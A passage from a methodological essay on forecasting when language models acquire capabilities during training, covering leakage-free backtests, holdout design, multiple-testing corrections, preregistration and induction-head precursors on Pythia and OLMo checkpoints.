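| Grouping tasks by when the model learned them | Group them by content or by results from older models | Only if the code repeats the grouping |
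| Dating a signal by its overall minimum or best lag | Use a rule that needs only the values so far | Yes |
| Shuffled cross-validation | Fit on earlier checkpoints and test on later ones | Yes |
| Later accuracy of related tasks | Use their accuracy up to the origin | Yes |

### Four things to hold out

A forecast can use no later information and still work for only one ability in one model. How far the result generalizes depends on which abilities and models the tester held out while building the forecasting rule.

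Holding out later time means fixing the forecasting rule using only information available up to the forecast origin, then scoring it on later checkpoints. Without this step, a result is not a forecast. On its own, this holdout covers one ability in one run, so a success could be luck.

Holding out a capability shows whether an indicator works beyond the capabilities used to find or fit it. The held-out capability must not be a near-copy of one used for fitting. Liu and colleagues' task list includes translating an English word into French capitals ("hello" to "BONJOUR") and translating a capitalized English word into lowercase French ("HELLO" to "bonjour"). A model that can translate "hello" and change the case of letters has most of what it needs for both tasks. If the tester fits on one and holds out the other, a good prediction shows little beyond the similarity of the two tasks. It is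 safer to hold out every task that shares the main skill, here English–French translation in either direction.

Holding out a seed tests whether the rule can track differences between runs that share a recipe, such as the scattered emergence times in PolyPythias. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquired capabilities earlier on average, so a rule based only on model size could do well on held-out sizes but would give identical forecasts for ten seeds of the same model.

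Holding out a whole suite changes the training text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the architecture and the checkpoint schedule all at once. A success is evidence that the indicator is not specific to one developer's recipe, but a failure is harder to interpret because any of these changes could have caused it. Howe froze the thresholds used on Pythia and applied them to OLMo and OLMo 2, two model families the project had not measured before.

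These holdouts can be combined, but a forecasting claim always needs the first. A rule tested on an unseen suite is still retrospective if it uses data from the full length of the suite's runs.

### Learning curves predicted from function vectors

A study can hold out a task and still use information from later checkpoints, as Liu and colleagues did in their main experiment on internal representations. For each of nine models, they left out one composite task at a time and used the other tasks' accuracy curves to predict its curve over up to the first trillion tokens of training.

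The method is kernel ridge regression. Let $S$ be the set of the other tasks and $c$ the held-out one. The matrix $K_S$ holds the similarity between the function vectors of every pair of tasks in $S$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The list $k_c$ holds the similarity between $c$ and each task in $S$, and $y_t$ holds the accuracy of each task in $S$ at training step $t$. The prediction $\hat a_c(t)$ is then

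$$\alpha_t = (K_S + \lambda I)^{-1} y_t, \qquad \hat a_c(t) = k_c^\top \alpha_t.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small penalty, between 0.0001 and 0.005, that stops the weights from becoming extreme. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\hat a_c(t) = w^\top y_t, \qquad w = (K_S + \lambda I)^{-1} k_c.$$

The weights $w$ do not depend on the training step $t$. The function vectors determine how much each of the other tasks counts, and all information about timing comes from $y_t$, the other tasks' accuracies at the step the method is predicting.

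Suppose the accuracy on a held-out task is predicted from two other tasks, A and B. The held-out task has a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.2 to B, A and B have a similarity of 0.3 to each other, and the penalty is negligible. The weights are then 0.92 for A and −0.08 for B. While the model scores zero on both tasks, the predicted accuracy is zero. When accuracy reaches 0.8 on A and 0.1 on B, the prediction becomes 0.73. The prediction jumps when accuracy on A jumps, with no earlier sign of the increase.

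Liu and colleagues found an average $R^2$ between 0.68 and 0.84 across 26 composite tasks, depending on the model. The average error in accuracy ranged from 0.068 to 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1. In OLMo 2 7B, $R^2$ was 0.99 for translating French into English capitals but 0.51 for translating English into French capitals. When they allowed only simple tasks in $S$, the error grew in all nine models, from an average of about 0.105 to 0.240.

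### Where the future enters

The largest leak is $y_t$ itself, the indirect exposure that worries market forecasters. Scrambling the checkpoints after 200 billion tokens would change every later prediction.

Liu and colleagues also smoothed the curves with a Gaussian kernel of width 1.0. The unit appears to be one checkpoint. If so, this is the same smoothing as in the example above, and even the value at the forecast origin includes later results. Before smoothing, they interpolated the other tasks' curves to match the held-out task's checkpoints, and a value interpolated between two checkpoints depends on the later one.

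They discarded curves that hardly changed during training. These were composite tasks that involve reversing a word, on which the models usually scored zero throughout. Of the 38 composite tasks listed, 12 end by reversing a word, as in turning "run" into "gninnur", which matches the drop from 38 to 26. For a forecaster, these 12 tasks are the negatives, for which the right prediction is no change. Someone at the forecast origin could not have removed them, because a task at zero might still be learned later.

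The function vectors depend on the outcome too, because they come only from correctly answered prompts. Liu and colleagues do not state which checkpoint they used. The vectors most likely come from a late checkpoint, perhaps the last, because the equations use one set for the whole run and a task can't have a vector until the model can do it. The released code should show which checkpoint was used, and is worth checking before using these vectors as an early indicator. If they do come from the end of training, the weights $w$ contain information from later in training as well as $y_t$.

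Liu and colleagues describe how they chose the layer for each model, but not how they chose the similarity setting $\sigma$, which they list to five decimal places. If they picked the $\sigma$ values that best reproduced the held-out curves, the reported errors are too low.

### How much the result establishes

Within a model, tasks with similar function vectors tend to have similar learning curves, including tasks whose curves were left out of the fit. The pattern appears in nine models from four families, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The method could also estimate a checkpoint's accuracy on an untested composite, but that would be an estimate of current accuracy rather than a forecast.

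However, the reported $R^2$ values are weaker evidence than they look. They are squared correlations, which don't depend on the height of the curve, so a prediction that is half the true accuracy at every step still scores 1. A squared correlation can also be high just because both curves mostly rise. A straight line through 20 checkpoints, drawn without any knowledge of the model or task, has an $R^2$ of 0.75 with a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through training, and 0.56 with one that jumps a quarter of the way through. The average over Liu and colleagues' nine models is also about 0.75. They report no comparison with a generic rising curve or with the plain average of the other tasks, so it is hard to say how much the function vectors contribute.

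The comparison with simple tasks adds to the doubt. Removing the other composites more than doubled the error but lowered the average $R^2$ only from 0.75 to 0.69, and in two models $R^2$ went up. The simple tasks were enough to predict the rough shape of a curve but not its height. Liu and colleagues conclude that composites share structure that their components lack. Another explanation is that the other composites include near-copies of the held-out task. If the 12 reversal tasks are the missing ones, 16 of the remaining 26 are translations with a small added step, such as capitalizing the result or giving its first letter. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out one task at a time and never a whole family.

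### The same study as a backtest

A true backtest of this idea could use OLMo 2 7B as the target, with a forecast origin of 200 billion tokens. The other tasks' later curves would have to come from a run that had already finished. Amber is an older model of the same size, so it can serve as the reference. The regression keeps its form, but each term gets a date:

$$\hat a_c(t_0 + h) = k_c(t_0)^\top\,\big(K_S(t_0) + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\, y_S^{\text{ref}}(t_0 + h).$$

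The similarities come from OLMo 2 at the origin $t_0$, and $y_S^{\text{ref}}$ contains Amber's accuracies $h$ tokens later. Because the two models may learn at different speeds, the forecaster can compare how many tokens each needed to learn the tasks that both had learned by the origin. If OLMo 2 needed half as many as Amber, the forecaster reads Amber's curves at twice the token count.

The forecaster may use the following:

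- OLMo 2's weights, activations and raw test scores up to 200 billion tokens.
- Amber's complete run, except for the curves of the held-out family.
- Settings chosen on older models alone, including $\sigma$, $\lambda$ and a layer stated as a fraction of the model's depth.
- Function vectors averaged over all prompts, whether or not the model answered them correctly.

The last item changes the method itself, which is necessary because the model still fails the tasks of interest at the forecast origin. It is unknown whether vectors from failed attempts contain enough information about the task, and this is the part of the idea that most needs testing.

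The split should remove a whole family at a time. Liu and colleagues' list has 4 simple translation tasks and 22 composites built on them. The tester would withhold the curves of all 26, using none of them for tuning, then repeat the test with the morphology family (2 simple tasks and 8 composites) and each remaining family. Some overlap will remain, since capitalizing a French word uses a skill that tasks outside the translation family also use. That is tolerable because new abilities usually reuse old ones, but the tester should report results for simple translation separately.

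Before looking at results from after the forecast origin, the tester would list every task in the family on which OLMo 2 scores below, say, 20% at 200 billion tokens. The reversal tasks stay on the list even if the model never learns them. The score is the forecast's average error against raw accuracy at each later checkpoint, because a squared correlation is undefined when accuracy stays at zero. A separate score measures how well the forecast predicts when accuracy passes 80%. It records a false alarm if only the forecast passes 80% and a miss if only the model does.

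Comparing the forecast with three alternatives would show what the internal measurements add. The first alternative predicts no change after the forecast origin. The second copies Amber's curve for the held-out task, adjusted for speed, as a sensible developer would for a task that an older model had already learned. If the function-vector forecast is no more accurate than this one, function vectors could still be useful for abilities that no older model has been tested on. The third keeps the regression but takes the similarities from Amber's activations instead of OLMo 2's. If it is equally accurate, the forecast works without internal measurements of the model it is predicting.

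## Choosing indicators without hindsight, and registering predictions

A forecasting rule that uses nothing from after its origin can still owe its success to hindsight selection, which means choosing the indicator after seeing the outcome. This happens when a tester tries many indicators on a finished run and reports the one that fitted. Scrambling the later checkpoints doesn't expose it, because the final code contains only the selected indicator.

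### How useless indicators come to look good

Take an indicator that has nothing to do with when a capability emerges, and a statistical test that such an indicator passes 5% of the time. If a tester tries $k$ of them, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^k.$$

For 13 indicators this is 49%, and for 100 it is over 99%. Searching 13 indicators is a small search, since measuring RankMe at every second layer of Pythia-410M gives 12 candidates before anyone varies the prompts or the threshold.

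Real candidates are rarely independent. RankMe probably differs little from one layer to the next, so 12 layers may amount to three or four independent tries. The chance of a false success is then lower than the formula gives, but finding out how much lower requires measuring how the candidates vary together.

Other choices count too. Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions that researchers can make after seeing how each option affects the result. Suppose a tester can choose among three layers, three prompt sets and two pass marks for the capability, and can smooth the curve or not. That makes 36 analyses of what looks like one indicator. Running only one of them doesn't remove the problem if a disappointing result would have led the tester to run another. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about prediction studies,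 where researchers can adjust features, settings and evaluations until the performance looks good.

Traders have struggled with this for longer, under the name of backtest overfitting. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, complained that analysts rarely report how many versions of a strategy they tried, so investors cannot judge how much of a good record is overfitting. In slides on the subject, Bailey gives limits. With two years of daily prices, a tester should try no more than 7 variations, and with five years no more than 45. The limits follow from a formula for the average score of the best of $N$ worthless strategies, in standard deviations above zero:

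$$E_N \approx (1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}\right] + \gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N e}\right].$$

Here $Z^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the normal curve, $e$ is 2.718 and $\gamma$ is 0.577. For 45 strategies, $E_N$ is 2.24. Traders usually score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the yearly return above a safe investment divided by how much that return fluctuates. For a worthless strategy tested over five years, this ratio has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. The best of 45 worthless strategies therefore on average has a Sharpe ratio of about 1, which looks like a decent investment.

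The same reasoning applies to checkpoints, with training runs in place of years. Given $n$ runs, the rank correlation between a useless indicator and the emergence times has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. If the best of $N$ useless indicators is to have an average correlation of no more than 0.5, we need roughly $1 + (E_N/0.5)^2$ runs. That is 13 runs for 13 indicators and 27 runs for 100. A modest search of Pythia-410M produces 840 versions of RankMe, which would require 42 runs if they were all independent, but PolyPythias has only ten runs at that size.

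More runs of the same kind don't always help in choosing an indicator. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It describes a neuron that is active for doctors in data where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the data cannot show whether the neuron responds to profession or sex. Likewise, if the previous-token score and RankMe changed together in every Pythia run, choosing between them on Pythia would be arbitrary, and only a run in which they changed differently could show which is the better indicator.

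### Selecting, correcting and scoring once

Nested selection keeps the choice of an indicator apart from its score. With ten runs and 13 candidates, it works like this:

1. Set one run aside.
2. On the other nine, compare all 13 indicators and their thresholds, and keep the best by a criterion fixed beforehand.
3. Apply that indicator to the run set aside, and record the error and the lead time.
4. Repeat until each run has had its turn.

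The average over the ten rounds estimates how well the whole procedure, including the search, would do on an eleventh seed. If six different indicators win step 2 across the ten rounds, the search has probably found nothing stable. Setting runs aside no longer protects against hindsight once the tester sees a poor average and adds a fourteenth indicator, because the results on those runs have then influenced the search.

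With too few runs to set any aside, a tester can divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of candidate indicators, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 13 candidates, the best one must achieve a result that a useless indicator would achieve only 0.38% of the time. This keeps the overall chance of a false success at or below 5%, however the candidates are related. Testing more candidates therefore requires more runs. With five runs, a useless indicator has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking them perfectly, so a tester who tries more than six indicators can't get a significant result, even if one of them ranks the runs perfectly. Searching 840 indicators requires at least eight runs.

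A permutation test wastes less statistical power. The tester shuffles the emergence times among the runs, recomputes every candidate's correlation and records the highest. After thousands of shuffles, the best candidate's actual correlation has to exceed 95% of the recorded values. Near-copies of an indicator have correlations that rise and fall together across shuffles, so they barely raise this threshold. White's Reality Check, a method from finance, is similar. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) explains that it tests the best strategy against the full set that the analyst examined.

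The penalty is smaller for stronger results. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) cites work by Harvey and Liu, who found that high Sharpe ratios need a much smaller discount than low ones. The Bonferroni correction has the same effect. With 13 candidates, a result that a useless indicator would match once in 100,000 tries becomes a 13-in-100,000 result, which is still strong, but a 1-in-100 result becomes a 13-in-100 result.

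All of these corrections depend on an honest count of the candidates tested, so a study should list every candidate with its score, including the layers and prompt sets that the tester abandoned. The list grows quickly because computing is cheap. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that preregistration supplies the friction that high costs used to provide, in response to some people's view that low costs make it pointless for AI experiments.

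The list should also identify the exact code. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* warns that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio when another program runs it. Switching between the two formulas for RankMe would likewise materially change the results of a checkpoint backtest.

The last safeguard is to score the frozen rule once, on data that played no part in making it. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of how networks represent fluid flow, enforced this with software. Its code would not open a sealed test set unless the named preregistration was on record and unmodified, and a frozen script then opened each set only once. The study amended its preregistration once, seven minutes after first registering it, when it had done two short trial runs and no evaluation.

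Such a rule is easy to break by accident. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), the researchers planned to see no outcomes until all sixty training runs had finished, but the pipeline evaluated each final checkpoint as soon as it was ready, so they saw outcomes early. They also corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448 after the evaluation and before the verdict. They disclosed both problems and report that they did not change the scientific protocol based on the outcomes, but readers have to take that on trust. In a checkpoint backtest, the easiest way to avoid seeing outcomes early is to use a script that prints nothing until it has finished.

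### What registration cannot do for public checkpoints

Preregistration separates prediction from postdiction. *Reproducibility* (2025) defines postdiction as forming or improving a hypothesis to explain data already observed. Venues for AI research do not require preregistration. It works well in a drug trial because nobody knows the outcome when the researchers file the plan. But Pythia's final checkpoints have been public since 2023, and many papers have plotted how the models change during training. If someone registered today that Pythia-410M will copy repeated sequences by step 1,000, the prediction would be worthless even with a genuine record, because they could already know the result.

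A researcher cannot unlearn those papers either. An AI assistant that suggests indicators may also have been trained on them, so its suggestions can contain unnoticed hindsight.

Registration still fixes the analysis, which reduces the 36 possible analyses to one. What it can't guarantee is that the researcher chose that one in ignorance. A registration on public checkpoints should therefore list which papers the team has read and which checkpoints it has already loaded. Some things can still be blind:

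| What stays blind | How | Who might already know the outcome | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability test | Someone outside the team writes the tasks after the freeze | Nobody, for those exact tasks | Similar tasks may have published learning curves |
| A suite the team has not examined | The team freezes the rule on Pythia, then opens OLMo | Other researchers and their readers | The team's ignorance rests on its word |
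| The next release | The team deposits the rule before the developers publish the weights | Only the developers | The release may lack the early checkpoints |
| New seeds | The team trains new runs after the freeze | Nobody | Most teams can afford only small models |

New seeds are the easiest to arrange. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) studies language models of 11.5 million parameters that learn a grammatical rule and then lose it. Li and Sreedhar reserved three seeds for a replication and trained 18 runs with them, which took about 8 GPU-hours. When they submitted the paper, they had not evaluated, inspected or plotted any of these runs, and they plan to score them once with frozen code.

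The same study also shows that using a new test can partly remove hindsight from predictions about an old model suite. Its test checks, for example, whether a model continues "Sue cried because" with "she". Li and Sreedhar registered four predictions about how public Pythia and OLMo models would do on it. Two passed and two failed, one by 0.008. They correctly predicted that smaller models would lose the rule more thoroughly, but they got some exact magnitudes wrong.

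### Registration in practice

Xun tested whether the point at which a model becomes steerable shifts with its size, and whether steerability builds up steadily during training. The plan, frozen in advance, fitted a line for each question and allowed three verdicts. For training time, the verdict was "fork A" if the 95% interval for the slope lay entirely below zero, "fork C" if it lay entirely above, and "indeterminate" otherwise. The overall verdict required agreement from a majority of the six model sizes. The plan also forbade lowering a threshold, switching to a different quantity, adding seeds or changing the grid of checkpoints. If the result was indeterminate, Xun could not claim a "law".

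Both questions came out indeterminate. The slope for size was 0.24, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.87, and the vote on training time split three to three. One of the votes for fork A came from an interval whose upper end was about six trillionths below zero. A frozen rule settles such a case mechanically, when an analyst could otherwise argue it either way. The rule for an OLMo 2 replication capped the verdict at "weak" for fewer than three model sizes. Xun ran two, so the verdict could not have been stronger than "weak" whatever the results.

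Xun's main finding is that probes can read a property long before intervening on it changes the model's answers. This was not one of the two registered hypotheses. Xun calls it descriptive and uses it to explain why the results for both hypotheses were indeterminate. The measurements followed the frozen plan, but the finding still needs a registered test.

Howe recorded predictions in dated commits to a public code repository and published an eleven-line "kill ledger" of what went wrong. Four entries were kill criteria set in advance, and most of the others were registered predictions or rules that failed. The most instructive entry concerns a probe that needs no labels, which Howe developed on runs of grokking, or delayed generalization. The probe gave 34,200 steps of warning in validation but failed a preregistered confirmation on fresh runs. It raised alarms on runs that could never generalize,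 and within individual runs it mostly detected the experimenter's intervention, not the coming change. The validation runs came from the same collection as the runs used to develop the probe, so holding them out did not show that the probe would work on new runs.

A 2026 forum post describes a simpler version of this practice. The researcher committed two files of predictions, four days apart, before training the small transformers they concerned. The theory was that a network's activations contain a feature only if the feature helps predict the next token. For features that don't help, the researcher predicted that a probe on the trained network would beat the same probe on an untrained one by at most 0.10. The margin was 0.15 for one such feature, the starting cell of a maze. The researcher weakened the theory, and the weaker version then failed on one of its two features, with a margin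 of 0.22. The researcher could not dismiss either result as a near miss, because the 0.10 limit was already on record.

Li and Sreedhar's ledger is longer, with 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. They marked a prediction unscoreable when a measurement failed its own preset checks or when an edit to the training text damaged unrelated abilities. Without such a category, a researcher can discard a bad result by blaming the instrument, or keep a good one that a faulty instrument produced. Li and Sreedhar also had a theory of which rules survive, based on counting the supporting evidence in the text. Both of its ranking predictions failed, and they found that the counter missed girls' names in web text altogether. Although a simpler counter, applied afterwards, fitted the losses well, they kept the two failures on record and left the simpler counter to be tested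 on the reserved seeds.

Ruan and colleagues registered formulas for models that did not exist yet. For a word-unscrambling task, the accuracy $Y$ follows

$$\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} = 2.00\,\log_{10} C - 6.11.$$

Here $C$ is the compute, in units of $10^{21}$ operations, that a Llama 2 model would need to match the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. The predicted accuracy is 47% at $C = 1{,}000$ and 87% at $C = 10{,}000$. They published the formulas with every coefficient in May 2024, so nobody could adjust the curve later. They promised an update after four months, and tested the formulas on 20 models available by September 1, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for abilities that seem to emerge suddenly held up well. Those for grade-school math without step-by-step reasoning were, in their words, "a bit off", but better than forecasts from compute. The formulas need the new model's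 scores on other benchmarks, so they predict one result from others, not a later state of a model from an earlier one.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.4 Thinking answer conversations from an earlier model's deployment to forecast how often it would misbehave with real users. They filed their forecasts with the Open Science Framework, a third-party registry, on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. On April 20, after the release, they filed new forecasts from an improved pipeline and left the categories, scoring and tests unchanged. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

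They then found two errors. One had weakened a baseline, and the other, a rate mistyped as 74 instead of 267.7 incidents per 100,000 responses, had favored their method. An appendix gives the results at every stage. For the hypothesis that the method would beat forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts, the p-value (how often chance alone would produce a result at least as good) was 0.135 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Reported alone, 0.047 would look like an ordinary significant result, but Williams and colleagues state that it should not count as confirmatory. Their primary hypothesis, that the method would beat simply repeating the previous model's rates, had no significant support at any stage.

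### Who vouches for the date

Git stamps each commit with the time on the author's computer. The author can change that time, or rewrite the whole history before making it public, so a commit reliably dates a prediction only if someone else received it at the time. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) still recommends timestamped commits as a lightweight procedure. Howe, who pushed commits publicly during the project, notes that this is not third-party registration.

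Private records are weaker evidence of when a prediction was made. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports freezing one plan in a private repository at 09:16:03 UTC on October 26, 2026, and publishes the file's hash. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy matches the original, but the paper acknowledges that no independent party recorded the time. Xun's ledger chains its entries by hash, so changing an old entry would break every later one. But an author who holds the only copy could rebuild the whole chain, and Xun promises to release the ledger only with the final version of the paper.

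A registry gives a prediction an independent date, but that date has to come before the analysis. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, has an OSF filing and a section listing its deviations from the plan, which few studies offer. The paper reports that the filing came before the preprint, but this does not show that it came before the analysis. The study of sixty training runs also had independent timestamps, from the code archive Software Heritage, but its researchers still saw results early.

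A repository is better for detail, since it can hold the exact code, every revision and the failures, while a registry is better for establishing the date. Neither shows whether a researcher has already looked at a public checkpoint, so moving from a repository to a registry adds little for a backtest on Pythia alone. It helps much more with a future release, because readers can check that the plan was filed before the release date instead of trusting that the team hadn't seen the checkpoints. Filing a copy of a finished plan takes minutes, so it makes sense to use both.

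### A registration for one Pythia-to-OLMo backtest

In the example below, a team tests whether a probe can predict which tasks OLMo 2 7B will learn by 200 billion tokens, among those it still fails after 21 billion. The team does all its tuning on Pythia.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Development | Pythia-1.4B, 6.9B and 12B, with tasks that the team writes itself |
| Test model | OLMo 2 7B, first training stage, exact file versions, 32-bit arithmetic, a different hash for every checkpoint |
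| Prior exposure | A list of the papers read and checkpoints loaded by each team member |
| Origin | 21 billion tokens (step 10,000 in Pythia) |
| Horizon | The last public checkpoint at or before 200 billion tokens |
| Tasks | An outsider writes 60 tasks in 20 families after the freeze; those with accuracy below 20% at the origin enter the test |
| Indicator | For each task, the AUROC of a linear probe that separates correct from incorrect proposed answers, minus the AUROC of the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights |
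| Layer rule | One quarter, one half or three quarters of the way through the layers, rounded down; nested selection on Pythia picks one, leaving out one model at a time |
| Event | Accuracy of at least 80% at two checkpoints in a row by the horizon |
| Baselines | The probability that OLMo 2 gives to the correct answer at the origin; Pythia-12B's accuracy on the same task at the horizon |
| Score | The indicator's own AUROC for telling learned tasks from unlearned ones |
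| Pass mark | A score of at least 0.75, and at least 0.10 above each baseline |
| Failure branch | If the test is valid but the score misses the mark, the team reports a failure, with no new layer, threshold or task list |
| Indeterminate branch | Fewer than 10 learned or 10 unlearned tasks; more than half the probes above 0.98 at the origin; a missing checkpoint or a failed hash check |
| Scoring | One script, run once, that prints nothing until the end |
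| Record | A public commit and a copy with a third-party registry, both before the outsider writes the tasks |

With 10 learned and 10 unlearned tasks, a useless indicator reaches an AUC of 0.75 about 3% of the time, and with 15 of each, about 1%. The real rates are somewhat higher because a model tends to learn related tasks together. The saturation clause is there because near-perfect probes, like Xun's, cannot rank tasks.

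The second baseline, which looks up an older model, matters most. The outsider should avoid the 91 tasks for which Liu and colleagues have already published learning data on OLMo 2.

Before the freeze, the team should also commit to stopping and publishing the result if the chosen probe scores below, say, 0.6 on the Pythia models left out during selection. Running the script on OLMo 2 anyway would use up a test model on a rule that had already failed. Once scored, OLMo 2 7B is no longer a blind test of this probe or any variant of it, so a revised rule would need another suite or a new release.

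## Forecasting induction heads from an earlier circuit

For most abilities, a team can find an indicator to freeze only by searching through finished runs. Induction is the main exception, because researchers understand the mechanism well enough to say which part has to form first. Howe built a forecasting rule on that part and tested it on public checkpoints, on new training runs, and on a language designed to make the rule fail.

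### Why the previous-token head comes first

In an attention head, the current token produces a list of numbers called a query, and each position in the text produces a list called a key. The head takes the most information from the positions whose keys best match the query. In the earlier example, the text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, much later, "Ada" again.

1. To predict "Lovelace", the head has to attend to the earlier "Lovelace" and copy it.
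2. In the first layer, the key at that position comes from the word "Lovelace" alone and carries no trace of "Ada".
3. A query built from "Ada" therefore finds nothing to match there. It can match the earlier "Ada", but copying from that position only produces "Ada" again.
4. The previous-token head fills the gap by recording at the "Lovelace" position that "Ada" came before it. A head in a later layer can build its key from that record, so its query for "Ada" finds the right word to copy.

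Removing a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model needs it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed what the model had to learn. In their "smeared key" models, the key at position $j$ is a blend of the keys for that token and the one before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where each head learns its own blend $\sigma(\alpha)$, between 0 and 1. This gives every head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. It is the altered architecture, mentioned earlier, that let one-layer models form induction heads. Two-layer models with smeared keys also improved at using earlier text sooner than ordinary ones did.

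Some models can copy without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a circuit in which one head finds the earlier "Ada" and passes on its position, and a second head attends to the next token. This circuit requires a model that stores positions alongside token information, as GPT-2 does. In a model that can use it, copying could appear without an earlier rise in the previous-token score.

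Even where induction requires the previous-token head, that head only has to form by the time induction works. It could be the last part to form, which would make the lead time zero. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, found hints of this in a simplified two-layer model. They froze different parts for the first 300 iterations and found that the second layer's matching was easier to learn before the first layer's than the other way round.

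In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested how much the previous-token head controls when induction appears. Their two-layer model saw two labeled examples and then had to label a third item that matched one of them. When they gave one first-layer head a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the start, the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, with much the same profile. When they also supplied that layer's output, the drop took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000, but it was still abrupt. The model still had to learn the matching and copying steps in the second layer. More kinds of item slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying. So two runs could form the same previous-token head at the same step but acquire induction at quite different times.

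### The order on public checkpoints

On the public models, Howe tracked the previous-token score, the prefix-matching score and the copying gain, which is how much repeating random tokens improves the model's predictions. The alarm is the previous-token score reaching 0.10, and the event is the copying gain reaching 2 nats.

| Model | Tokens | Previous-token score | Prefix-matching score | Copying gain (nats) |
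|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Pythia | 2.10 billion | not given | 0.93 | 9.7 |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | not given | 0.71 |
| OLMo | 12 billion | not given | not given | above 2 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | not given | −0.14 |
| OLMo 2 | 21 billion | not given | not given | above 2 |

Between two neighboring checkpoints, Pythia went from making no use of the repetition to using it almost perfectly. The gain was 9.7 nats, compared with a loss of 10.8 nats from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. At the earlier checkpoint, the previous-token score was already about ten times its baseline.

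The previous-token alarm came earlier than the loss threshold in four of the five Pythia models, even though the threshold was chosen with knowledge of the outcomes. Howe reports leads of one to eight checkpoints, but the longest is suspicious. Copying appears by step 1,000, and eight public checkpoints before that is step 4, when the model has barely begun to train. The long lead may be explained by a late outlier, which Howe mentions broke the original definition of the event in one model.

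The OLMo tests were stricter because Howe had frozen the thresholds and registered three predictions before measuring either family. All three held in both. The evidence is clearer for OLMo 2, which had a previous-token head at 1 billion tokens but did not benefit from repetition at all. OLMo already copied a little at 8 billion tokens, where repetition gave a gain of 0.71 nats, roughly doubling the probability of the right token. With an event threshold of 0.5 nats instead of 2, copying would have counted as present at that checkpoint.

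These results show that the previous-token head comes before copying, which is much weaker than forecasting when copying will arrive. Judging from the OLMo 2 checkpoints, the lead could be anything from almost nothing to 21 billion tokens, and the order would hold across that whole range.

The thresholds also made it easy for the alarm to come before the event. The alarm requires a single early head to put a tenth of its attention on the previous token, while the event requires a sevenfold gain in probability. Many quantities that start rising early in training would have crossed a low threshold before copying crossed a high one. All seven public models also acquired induction, so none of them could produce a false alarm.

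A different way of counting can reverse the order. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu dated induction to the first checkpoint with at least 3 strong induction heads, and previous-token attention to the first with at least 30 fairly strong previous-token heads. In OLMo 1B, induction came at 23 billion tokens and previous-token attention at 117 billion. In Pythia 1B and OLMoE, both appeared at the same checkpoint. This doesn't contradict Howe, whose rule needs only one previous-token head, but it shows how much the order depends on the two thresholds.

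Xu's measurements support Howe's date for Pythia. At step 512, the head that would become Pythia 1B's strongest induction head was still near baseline, at 3.9 times the level of evenly spread attention. At step 1,000, the model's strongest head was at 125 times that level. Pythia 1B is therefore the fourth Pythia size in which induction heads form between these two checkpoints.

Xu also found that the heads performing induction change during training. In each of the three models, the first set of heads to pass the induction test and the set that passed at the end of training shared only about a third of their combined members. A forecast about a particular head could therefore fail even though the model can still do induction. Howe avoids this problem by defining the event in terms of behavior and taking the highest score across heads.

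### Thirty seeds and fifteen blocked runs

To get dated forecasts, Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which each token's successor depends on the token itself, and stretches of text repeat at varying distances. The distances vary because Howe found in a trial run of the first design that a model could copy by always looking back a fixed number of tokens instead of using induction.

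Thirty of the models could learn induction and differed only in their seed. The other 15 were blocked runs. Ten of those trained on the same language without repetition, so copying never helped, and five had one layer instead of two, so they could not form an induction head.

The previous-token alarm and the loss alarm ranked the 30 runs equally well, each with a correlation of 0.977. The 95% interval for the previous-token correlation was 0.911 to 0.995. The previous-token alarm had a median lead of 975 steps, and its leads ranged only from 825 to 1,125 steps, although the events were spread over 1,750 steps. The loss alarm had a median lead of 50 steps and sometimes went off 25 steps after the event.

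The models get slightly better at copying before the jump, but Howe found that this early improvement did not predict the event times (correlation −0.03).

No blocked run set off the alarm. Howe had registered the prediction that the previous-token head would form even without repetition and cause false alarms. But in this language the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one, so without repetition, looking one token back doesn't help a model predict the next. The absence of false alarms is therefore partly due to the simplicity of the language. In these runs the previous-token head seems to form only as part of learning to copy, and the alarm detects the first half of that process.

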